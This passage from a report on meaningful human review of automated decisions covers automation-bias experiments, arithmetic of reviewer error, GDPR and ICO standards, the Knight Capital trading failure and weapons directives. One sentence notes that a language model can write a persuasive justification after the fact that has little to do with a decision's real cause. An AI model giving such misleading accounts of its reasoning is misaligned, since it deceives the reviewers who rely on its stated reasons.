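|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The exact figures may not hold in a hospital, where a real system would hopefully be wrong less than 30% of the time. Fewer mistakes would give the radiologists more reason to trust it.

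Reviewers miss some of a machine's mistakes because the cases are hard and they don't know the answer either, not because they are biased. Goddard pooled four medical experiments, three on reading heart traces and one on checking drug orders. Participants who had misleading computer output made the wrong decision 54% of the time, compared with 42% in the groups that worked without it. Misleading output raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter, but many participants would have been wrong anyway.

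Language models, the software behind chatbots, can mislead experts in the same way. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a state-of-the-art language model gave them wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent, confident prose makes people more likely to accept a mistake, but the studies it covers had not tested this directly.

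Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared how readily people followed advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. They found no general automation bias among the officials they tested, meaning that the officials did not generally defer more to the algorithm. This suggests that some apparent faith in computers is an ordinary willingness to take advice. The officials may still have missed the algorithm's mistakes, since they could have followed bad advice from either source equally often.

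A person can also ignore a machine's advice and still be a poor check on it. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some participants were advised by a discriminatory AI, and others by one that its programmers had made fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove it.

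EU Policy Lab (2024) says that these professionals "largely ignored" the AI's advice, while a later summary says that they followed it in 55% of cases. Both could be right if each decision was a choice between two options, because someone who ignored the AI would then agree with it about half the time.

The result on gender bias does not carry over to companies, because they have no gender. But officials have preferences about companies too. An official who would rather keep working with a supplier she knows may accept the software's mistaken exclusion of a newcomer, but check much more carefully when it excludes the familiar firm.

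### Is the combination better than the machine alone?

To tell whether adding a person is worthwhile, researchers have to measure the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that did this. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly how a prior review works. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary), which statisticians usually consider small.

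The effect of combining humans with an AI depends heavily on which is better at the task. When the humans were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a human made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

One team that Vaccaro and colleagues cite used the same experimental design for several tasks. An AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. People who saw the AI's answer reached 69%, less than the AI alone. In a test on bird pictures, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Neither task depends on personal data, so the results are fairly relevant to a marketplace that removes reviews or a factory that inspects parts.

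Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figure may be somewhat off. But extraction errors are unlikely to have produced the same pattern that the team found by hand in 2024.

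### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no decision

Suppose software decides whether to renew licences and gets a proportion *p* of the cases wrong. A reviewer looks at every case and corrects a share *h* of the mistakes, which leaves *p*(1 − *h*). She also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions, which adds (1 − *p*)*f*. Since there are only two possible answers, overturning a wrong decision always makes it right, and overturning a right one always makes it wrong. The final error rate is therefore:

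*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Let *h* be 40% and *f* be 1%. Neither value is far-fetched. Skitka's students resisted 35% of the wrong recommendations. In a search task by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students reported a target that wasn't there about 1% of the time. For 10,000 decisions, the formula gives:

| | Software wrong in 10% of cases | Software wrong in 2% of cases |
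|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Mistakes the reviewer corrects | 400 | 80 |
| Mistakes the reviewer adds | 90 | 98 |
| Wrong after review | 690 | 218 |
| Final error rate | 6.9% | 2.18% |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns. She prevents almost a third of the mistakes when the software is less accurate but increases their number when it is more accurate, because she then has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to overturn wrongly.

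Review reduces the number of mistakes only if *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, or equivalently if *p* exceeds *f*/(*f* + *h*). With these values, the threshold is about 2.4%. But *h* probably falls below 40% as the software improves. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the mistakes because they have become rare and she no longer expects them, the threshold rises to about 4.8%.

### When one mistake is worse than another

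The table gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes are seldom equally serious. For example, if software inspects brake discs at a factory, selling a cracked disc might cost 100 times as much as scrapping a sound one.

If the reviewer checks 10,000 discs that the software has passed, 200 of them may be cracked. She finds 80 of those and scraps 98 sound discs by mistake, so the number of mistakes rises from 200 to 218. But if a missed cracked disc costs 100 units and a scrapped sound disc costs one, the total cost of mistakes falls from 20,000 units to 12,098. The review is worth having as long as it saves at least as much as her wages.

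Now suppose she checks 10,000 discs that the software rejected, of which 1,000 are sound. She releases 400 of the sound discs and 90 cracked ones. The number of mistakes falls from 1,000 to 690, but the cost rises from 1,000 units to 9,600. The factory would do better to scrap every disc the software rejects.

In general, review is worthwhile if *ph* times the benefit of correcting a mistake is greater than (1 − *p*)*f* times the harm of adding one. For the software that is wrong in 2% of cases, the benefit of correcting a mistake has to be a little over 1.2 times the harm of adding one.

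These values are harder to set for a public authority than for a factory. If the food authority wrongly closes the soup company's plant, the mistake harms the owner and the workers. If it wrongly renews the licence, people who eat the soup may fall ill. Nobody can say whether a review does more good than harm until someone decides how many wrongful closures are as bad as one outbreak of food poisoning. The authority may also have its own reasons to weigh the two differently, because outbreaks usually get more news coverage than plant closures.

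### Which findings carry over

The percentages from these experiments do not transfer to a licensing office or a control room, but the main patterns probably do. Skitka's task resembles Maria's work quite closely, since both involve gauges, a map and a system that raises alarms. But Maria has years of practice, and her software may fail once a month, whereas the students' aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour. Her practice should help her notice failures, but their rarity should make that harder. The search experiments are most relevant to customs officers who examine X-rays of cargo and to inspectors who look for flaws in products.

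Most experiments also gave people a fixed set of information and asked for an answer. But the inspector who suspects that the soup company's sensor is faulty can call the plant. What she learns there may make her better at the task than the software, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and software works well in that situation. An inspector who sees only the software's readings is closer to the people who judged the hotel reviews.

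Review on request should work considerably better than these experiments suggest. Mistakes are more common among contested decisions, so the reviewer has less reason to assume the software was right, and she knows from the objection where to look. Her *h* should therefore be higher. This is an inference, since the people in the experiments were not responding to complaints.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

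Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment, in which 144 students did the same flight task alone or in pairs. Some received ordinary training. Others were told that they must verify every recommendation, and a third group was also taught about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with each recommendation.

Only the explanation had a measurable effect. Students who heard it followed 43% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 64% after ordinary training, so *h* in the formula rose from 36% to 57%. If *f* stayed at 1%, review of the more accurate licensing software would become worthwhile, lowering the final error rate from 2% to 1.84%. However, the explanation did not reduce the number of unannounced events that students missed, and they took the test straight after the training, so the result doesn't show whether the effect lasts. The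 order to verify everything made no significant difference, which suggests that a similar instruction in a staff manual may not solve the problem.

Students who worked in pairs made as many errors as those who worked alone. Both members monitored the same events together, so each may have relied on the other. The AI Act requires two people to verify biometric matches separately, which avoids that weakness. For searches for rare targets, Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the effect of rarity and another in which a second reader did not.

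*Check the box!*, an article on AI in personnel selection, cites flight simulations in which making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect, but the pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. An employer may therefore need to do more than name a reviewer to make her feel responsible for a decision.

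It is unclear whether people catch more mistakes when software explains its output, as many developers hope they will. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference to performance. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more with AI that provided explanations, but they may not have caught more mistakes. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow it will raise their accuracy even if it also persuades them to accept its errors.

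The way the software presents its advice may matter more. In studies cited in Goddard's review, people were less likely to follow wrong advice if it was less prominent on the screen, or if the system updated its stated confidence with each piece of advice. Some evidence also suggests that people under time pressure do better with information about a problem than with a command. On that evidence, Maria's screen should display "load 40% above limit" and leave out "disconnect district 12".

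A reviewer who decides before seeing the software's answer has something to compare it with. Goddard describes four medical studies in which clinicians answered a question, consulted a computer and then answered again. In 6% to 11% of cases, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so deciding first does not fully protect people from bad advice. The computer still helped on balance in one of these studies, where clinicians reached the right diagnosis only after the consultation in 12% of cases and abandoned it in 6%. The studies cannot show how much deciding first helps, because they did not include a group that saw the advice from the start. Deciding first also means that the reviewer does all the work the software was supposed to save.

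**Planted errors.** Airport security systems in many countries insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately notifies her that it was a test. To find out whether such tests also make people better at finding real targets, Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for the letter T among Ls in 250 displays, only 10% of which contained a T. Adding about 50 test displays with feedback helped the students find more of the real targets without noticeably increasing false alarms.

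The tests seem to work because they make the target appear more common, which leads people to look for its features. In another experiment, students searched for two letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the tests. If an authority plants files with faulty sensor readings, its officials may therefore become good at spotting faulty sensors but still overlook a cold store that was empty for cleaning.

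Other studies are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms (a higher *f*). In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people screen the images.

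Planted errors can help an authority estimate *h* even if they do not make anyone more attentive. An authority usually cannot calculate *h* from its ordinary files, because it does not know which of the decisions its officials confirmed were wrong. If it plants 50 wrong decisions and the officials correct 20, the estimate is 40%. This will be too high if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones.

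## What makes a human review meaningful?

A human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, and uses them. Lawyers have worked out most of this standard for decisions about people, but little of it depends on personal data, so most of it can also apply to decisions about licences, listings and power cuts.

### Where the standard comes from

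The European Data Protection Board endorsed guidelines on automated decisions in 2018. According to the summary in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone rubber-stamp the software's output without real authority or competence to change it. A decision falls outside the article if a human reviews it and takes other factors into account. When a person requests a review, the reviewer must have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has quoted this passage to British organisations.

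Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna examined more than 70 rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents, and found that courts often accepted a limited human role as enough to take a decision outside Article 22. They also found that courts and regulators had begun to look at the organisation around the reviewer, including its reporting lines and staff training. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that humans played little more than a symbolic role in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers suspected of fraud.

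We can learn less about nominal review from a much larger case against Uber. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the regulator objected that Uber had deactivated accounts with no human involvement. Uber disputes part of this and said it would appeal.

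The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), dated 31 March 2026, sets the most detailed standard. Under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should assess the decision while it can still change, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data and factors. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful review.

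This guidance still appears to be a draft. The ICO had planned to publish the final version in summer 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but the ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts must take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

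### Seven conditions

The ICO's criteria cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they omit time and freedom from pressure to agree. Adding these two makes seven conditions. Suppose that Ingrid, an official at the food authority, has to confirm the refusal of the soup company's licence.

Her review has to come while it can still prevent the harm. If the software emails the refusal at two in the morning and Ingrid confirms it at nine, the company may already have cancelled its deliveries. The system's log records both times, so the delay can be checked. The deadline for a review on request depends on how soon the harm becomes hard to undo. The ICO's draft allows organisations up to a month to respond, and two more months for complex requests, which is too long for a plant that has to close on Friday.

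Ingrid also needs the authority to change the outcome. She may have that authority under her job description, but the only options on her screen may be "confirm" and "refer to manager", and the manager may send nearly every referral back for confirmation. An auditor could discover this by checking her software permissions and what happened to the cases in which she disagreed.

Competence means understanding both the subject and the system. An official who knows food law well may not realise that the software treats a sensor lying on a technician's bench as if it were still in the cold store. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes guidance in which the ICO wanted reviewers to have a healthy scepticism and some idea of how often the system could be wrong. Training attendance records are weak evidence that Ingrid has either. A better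 test would be to give her some files with known answers, including a few that the software got wrong, and see how she does.

Ingrid needs more information than the machine's output. If she sees only "refuse, 94%", she can agree or guess. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends that reviewers have access to the original facts the system used, but if the sensor readings were faulty, they would only confirm the refusal. She also needs something the software did not have, such as the maintenance log. One of the ICO's examples has the same weakness. It treats a warning to an employee for lateness as meaningfully reviewed because a manager looked at the data from the clocking-in system, but those data would not show that the clock was wrong. Access logs show which documents a reviewer opened. If her notes mention only facts from the software's summary, she probably did not look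 further.

The reviewer needs enough time for the difficult cases. If Ingrid has 60 files to review in seven and a half hours, she has an average of seven and a half minutes for each. That may be enough. If 55 files take two minutes each, she has more than an hour for each of the other five. But if 30 files require a phone call, she will have to confirm some without calling. An auditor can therefore learn little from the average review time and should look at the time spent on cases that needed investigation. Even those figures can overstate the time spent on review, because a reviewer may leave a file open during lunch.

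Pressure to agree can undermine a reviewer who has everything else she needs, even if nobody threatens her. Ingrid may feel it if she can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write two pages to overturn it, and her manager then calls to ask why her figures differ from her colleagues'. The Nevada agency's plan to investigate discrepancies when a referee revised the software's draft could have a similar effect. To detect such pressure, an auditor can compare the work involved in agreeing and disagreeing, read the criteria for staff appraisals, and ask what happened to people who often overrode the system. A quota of overrides would create pressure to disagree, and Ingrid might overturn correct decisions to meet it.

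Finally, the reviewer has to use her powers. Useful evidence would be how she responds to planted errors, how many of the refusals she confirmed later proved wrong, and whether she gives the same reason, word for word, in many files. The number of overrides is weaker evidence, since a low number may only mean that the software is accurate.

A review that meets all seven conditions can still reach the wrong answer. The experiments on reviewers suggest that when the software is accurate, even a conscientious person may add more mistakes than she removes. Meeting the conditions shows that someone really tested the machine's output, but not that the test was worth doing.

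### What the UK regulator found among employers

Many employers seem to believe their human review is meaningful when it is not. Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers voluntarily told the ICO how they used automation in recruitment. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of those using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Most had thought their tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates.

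The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a case study of a manager using a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. She can also read each candidate's answers, and she was trained to review all the scores. But she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, although a human clicked the button. It considers a review meaningful if a recruiter weighs up every candidate's score, profile and responses, with access to other material such as a CV.

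The manager in the case study seems to have had the authority, training and information she needed, so an inspector who checked only those would have approved the process. But she did not use them for the red candidates, perhaps because there were too many applications. Employers could not consistently show that they had dealt with this risk.

These findings come from voluntary conversations, not an audit, and the ICO does not say how many of the employers had a nominal review. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than the rest, in which case the problem is more common among other employers. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals reported fully automated rejections.

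The same thing could easily happen to companies. If software ranks 80 bids for a public contract and an official reads only the top ten, the other 70 bidders get no meaningful review, even if she signs every rejection. Combined figures for all 80 bids could hide this, so an auditor should compare the time she spent on the bids the software favoured with the time she spent on the rest.

### Why a reviewer needs reasons

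Ingrid can test a refusal much more easily if she knows what it is based on. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, argue that detailed reasons, especially about the information and data used, are a precondition for any human review. They describe an official who only pushes the final button after software has done most of the investigation. Without reasons, the official would have to search all the relevant databases by hand to check the result, and few officials would have time to do that except in exceptional cases. The procedure would therefore steer officials towards the software's answer even if they had no psychological tendency to trust machines.

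Access to the program's code does not solve this. The code may be proprietary, only specialists can interpret it, and a language model's code gives no specific insight into an individual decision. In a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, the CJEU criticised self-learning systems. Galetta and Hofmann read the judgment as ruling out technology that humans cannot review because they do not know what information it took into account, how it processed that information, by what criteria and with what result. They do not read it as a ban on machine learning. They note that the court's remark was arguably not essential to its ruling, so it may carry less weight in later cases.

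In 2022, a dispute over forestry funding in the Italian region of Puglia reached the regional administrative court. It concerned the lack of concrete knowledge about how an algorithm had ranked the applications. An official who re-examined such a ranking without knowing the method could check whether the area of an applicant's forest was correct, but not whether the ranking gave it too much weight.

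An explanation such as "food safety risk: high" is almost useless to Ingrid. "Sensor 14 was above the limit on nine days in March" at least gives her a sensor to ask about. She may still not ask, and the experiments give little reason to think that explanations alone make people catch more mistakes. The reasons also have to describe what actually produced the refusal. A language model can write a persuasive justification afterwards that has little to do with the actual cause, so Ingrid should be able to trace the stated reasons to particular readings and a particular rule.

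### Meaningful human control

The debate about autonomous weapons produced a similar idea, "meaningful human control". Someone can press a button without understanding what the weapon will do, so pressing it does not show that they were in control.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons ("tracking"), and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands the system ("tracing").

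A system that refuses the soup company's licence because an empty cold store was warm does not respond to the reason for the temperature rule, so it fails the tracking condition. Ingrid's confirmation does not correct this failure unless she responds to that reason herself. If she does not understand the system, her signature does not satisfy the tracing condition either, though the engineer who tested the software might satisfy it.

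Neither condition requires a person to look at every case. Software that lets companies report an empty cold store, and checks the report, might track the rule's purpose better than an official with seven minutes per file. The theory therefore applies to the whole arrangement of people and software, while the seven conditions apply to a human reviewer within it. The theory also leaves open which reasons are relevant. The owner wants to stay in business and the public wants safe soup, and the licensing statute has to determine how much each counts.

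### Taking part in a decision or correcting it

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two ways a human can affect an automated decision. Her role is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her. It is corrective if the system decides by default but she can prevent, change or override the result. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

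On a well-known scale of automation, "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes it in time" are neighbouring levels. Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind, because the human is necessary only in the first. A prior review that the software must wait for is of the first kind, and supervision is of the second. Review on request fits less neatly, because a reviewer who handles a complaint reverses a decision that has already taken effect. In the corrective roles that Baum and Laux describe, the human either intervenes before a decision takes effect or changes how the system will decide in future.

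They claim that well-implemented supervision under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the human participation that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything takes part in each decision without overseeing any of them. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

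This argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but invented figures can show when it holds. Suppose the licensing software makes 40 decisions a day, or 10,000 a year, and gets 200 of them wrong. A faulty update causes 150 of the mistakes, at 15 a day for ten days, and the other 50 are scattered over the year. An official who approves everything catches none. A supervisor who notices the jump in refusals and stops the software after three days prevents 105 mistakes, leaving 95. That is also fewer than the 218 left by the reviewer in the earlier calculation, who corrected 80 of 200 mistakes but added 98.

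If all 200 mistakes were scattered, the refusal rate would look normal and the supervisor would probably catch none. The sensor on the bench is a mistake of this kind, and someone has to look at the soup company's file to find it.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair because it sets good supervision against bad review, and supervision can be nominal too. Baum and Laux acknowledge that an overseer has to stay vigilant without the engagement of taking part, and often with less practice. It also matters what happens if the human is absent. If customs software needs an official's approval before it orders the destruction of a suspect shipment, the goods are safe while the official is away. If the official only has a veto, the goods are destroyed. On a power grid, waiting for an absent person could let a failure spread, so a veto is safer there.

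The criticism of Article 22 applies best to the article's wording alone. The European guidelines and the British statute already reject token involvement, so an organisation that follows either cannot simply add a person to the process. But the criticism is right that a person's presence proves little. The soup company can know that a reviewer approved a decision and still know very little about whether she could have caught a mistake.

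One person can have both roles, but then she has to be critical of a process she helps run. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer who looks for patterns across many decisions. They also describe a clinician who has worked with a patient-monitoring system for so long that she sees risk in the system's terms, even when she overrides it. An official who learned her job from the software's risk categories may have the same difficulty. Regular inspections of actual plants might give her an independent view, but freedom from pressure would not.

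### What changes without a data subject

The ICO's draft relies on the affected person to supply facts that the system missed. Affected companies can do this well, but when nobody can object in time, as with a power cut or a closed network port, the reviewer has to look for the missing facts unprompted, for example by checking a list of patients who use ventilators or asking which other systems use the port.

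Organisations also lose a warning sign when nobody can contest a decision. The ICO advises them to monitor how often reviewers change contested decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. Without objections, an absence of changes doesn't show that the system works, so organisations have to examine samples or plant errors to learn whether their reviewers notice mistakes.

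Decisions that use no personal data may be easier to review in one respect, because the reviewer can often check the software's answer against something physical. An inspector can test a sensor, open a crate or measure a voltage. By contrast, a recruiter who doubts a candidate's "resourcefulness" score has no instrument to check it with.

Trade secrets can keep information from both the reviewer and the company affected by the decision. The software supplier may want to protect its model, and the file may contain secrets of the company's competitors. If software ranks bids for a public contract, for example, an excluded bidder should not see its rivals' cost calculations, but the reviewer can read them in confidence and explain to the bidder what went wrong with its own bid. This does not work if the supplier withholds the basis of the ranking from the reviewer too, because then nobody outside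 the supplier can test it. A public buyer can prevent this by making reviewers' access a condition of its contract with the supplier.

The necessary expertise may also be technical, and the person who has it may lack the authority to change the decision. Suppose customs software classifies a shipment of resin under a code with a higher duty. The customs official can change the code but can't interpret the laboratory analysis, and the chemist who can interpret it has no power over the duty. They can do the review together if the chemist explains her finding well enough for the official to question it. If the only available expert works for the company that sold the software, she has a reason to defend its classification.

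The ICO's definition of a decision would also need to change. Under the draft, a system that applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, does not make a decision of its own. If a standard for companies copied this definition, it could leave out the temperature limit for cold stores, as Canada's directive probably does.

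## What can human oversight achieve when decisions are too fast or too many to review?

If software makes 10,000 decisions a day and a human needs six minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours. A reviewer who works 6.5 productive hours a day can review 65 decisions, so the organisation needs about 154 reviewers at work every day. If the software also runs at weekends and each reviewer works 220 days a year, the organisation has to employ about 255.

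Ten reviewers can examine 650 decisions properly, or glance at all 10,000 for an average of 23 seconds each. The second option puts a human's name on every file, but it doesn't give reviewers the time that meaningful review requires.

Hiring more reviewers can in principle solve the problem of too many decisions, but not the problem of speed. If a grid has to shed load within a second to avoid collapse, 154 people in Maria's control room would be no quicker than one. They could still set limits in advance, stop the system once it starts to go wrong, or review its decisions afterwards.

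Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can correct it in the moment, but a person can decide beforehand how close an obstacle has to be before the car brakes, and revise that distance after seeing how the car behaves. They call this anticipatory oversight.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. Knight lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

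Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not retest the function.

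When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

Before the market opened, starting at 8:01, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms and did not display the limits staff were supposed to enforce. It also lagged on busy days, so some of its figures were wrong.

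The technicians then tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight had human supervision in the sense that people watched the system and tried to intervene, but their most useful opportunities came earlier. The SEC concluded that if a second technician had checked the installation on all eight servers, the check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the whole event. After 9:30, the staff mainly needed a rule to disconnect first and look for the cause later.

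An automatic limit would have been faster still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades piled up, but had not connected it to a system that could block orders. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. At that pace, even a $200 million limit would have stopped the program after about a minute and a half.

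Other investors could not protect themselves by objecting. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have.

### Would the European rules have helped?

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), of which the UK kept a copy, sets the EU's rules for trading firms that use algorithms. Under these rules, people do most of their work before and after trading, and automatic limits apply during it. Nobody has to approve individual orders.

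A firm must test a new or substantially changed algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must also record who made each material change and who approved it. These duties might not have saved Knight. Its new code worked correctly on seven servers, so it would probably have passed a test. The fault lay in the installation, and the provisions on testing and authorisation do not expressly require a second person to check each server.

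The limits would have helped Knight more. Before using an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of exchanges it uses. Article 15 adds a control that closely fits Knight's failure. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. That person can then take an hour to find the fault, because the losses have stopped growing.

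Article 16 of the European Commission's regulation requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder. Knight's senior staff noticed the growing position, so monitoring alone would have added little. Automatic alerts, which the regulation also calls for, could have shown them much sooner that something had breached a limit.

Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation also requires the firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, explains that a single decision has to be enough to withdraw them all. In Knight's case, exchanges had already executed millions of orders, and cancelling the rest would not have undone those trades or stopped the program from sending more, so someone also had to disconnect it. The regulation's testing rules separately require that a firm can switch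 an algorithm off where necessary.

These rules would probably have covered Knight's program, because it divided each order into smaller ones and so determined their size and number. There is some doubt because the SEC called the program a router, and EU law does not count software that only routes orders to an exchange as algorithmic trading, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains.

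A firm cannot avoid the EU's algorithmic trading rules by adding a trader to the process, although it might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a human. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports ESMA's view that trading is still algorithmic when humans intervene, as long as an algorithm determines any individual parameter of the order.

The Knight case also shows the danger of relying on rules alone. A US rule already required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders. When Knight's staff assessed the firm's compliance, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without asking what would happen if the program malfunctioned. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under that rule. European supervision has also been uneven. ESMA (2026) issued guidance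 to national supervisors in February 2026 because their practices had diverged on matters including testing and the controls applied before an order goes out.

### Missiles that arrive too fast or in too great a number

Armed forces defending a ship against missiles also face decisions that are too fast and too many to review. The US Department of Defense issued directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before development and again before they are fielded.

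The 2023 version exempts some defensive systems from that approval. They must operate under human supervision and attack objects, not people. They must also protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles, or deployed uncrewed ones, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which either leave too little time to decide or involve more weapons than defenders can deal with one by one.

An operator cannot study each incoming missile, but she can decide when to turn the system on and off. The directive requires clear procedures for both. It also defines a supervised weapon as one that lets operators end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. Meeting that definition takes more than a stop button. Knight's staff could have disconnected their program at any time, but they did not realize soon enough that they should.

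Like the trading rules, the directive also sets limits in advance. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

Automated trading and missile defence differ in what happens when the system stops. A broker can set tight limits because a halt in trading loses it only some business, whereas a ship that switches off its missile defence may sink. If the defence system mistakes an airliner for a missile, the first interceptor may destroy the aircraft before anyone can react, so the operator can only prevent a second launch. When a decision is both immediate and irreversible, oversight has to come almost entirely from testing the system and restricting where and when it may act.

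### Examining a sample

When decisions are too many to review but not too fast, an organisation could, for example, have its ten reviewers check a random 650 of the day's 10,000 decisions. If the software gets 2% wrong, the sample will contain about 13 of the 200 mistakes, so even perfect reviewers would leave about 187 uncorrected.

Sampling is much better at measuring how well the software works. Suppose a faulty update raises the error rate from 2% to 10%. A sample of 650 decisions will then contain about 65 mistakes. Reviewers who catch only 40% of mistakes would find 26 instead of the usual five, and somebody should notice the increase the same day. But the reviewers would underestimate the ordinary error rate, putting it at 0.8% instead of 2%, because they would usually find only five mistakes in the sample.

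Uncommon faults can escape a sample for days. If an organisation examines a share *s* of its decisions and a fault affects *k* of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If a reviewer checks a random 6.5% of decisions and five a day are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty decision is about 29% on any one day and 90% over a week. By the end of the week, about 35 companies have received a wrong decision, and the reviewer still has to recognise the fault.

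An organisation is more likely to find mistakes if it examines more of the decisions that look risky. It still needs to examine a random sample, as Finnish Customs does, because risk criteria only cover the kinds of mistake that somebody has already thought of.

### Referring uncertain cases to a human

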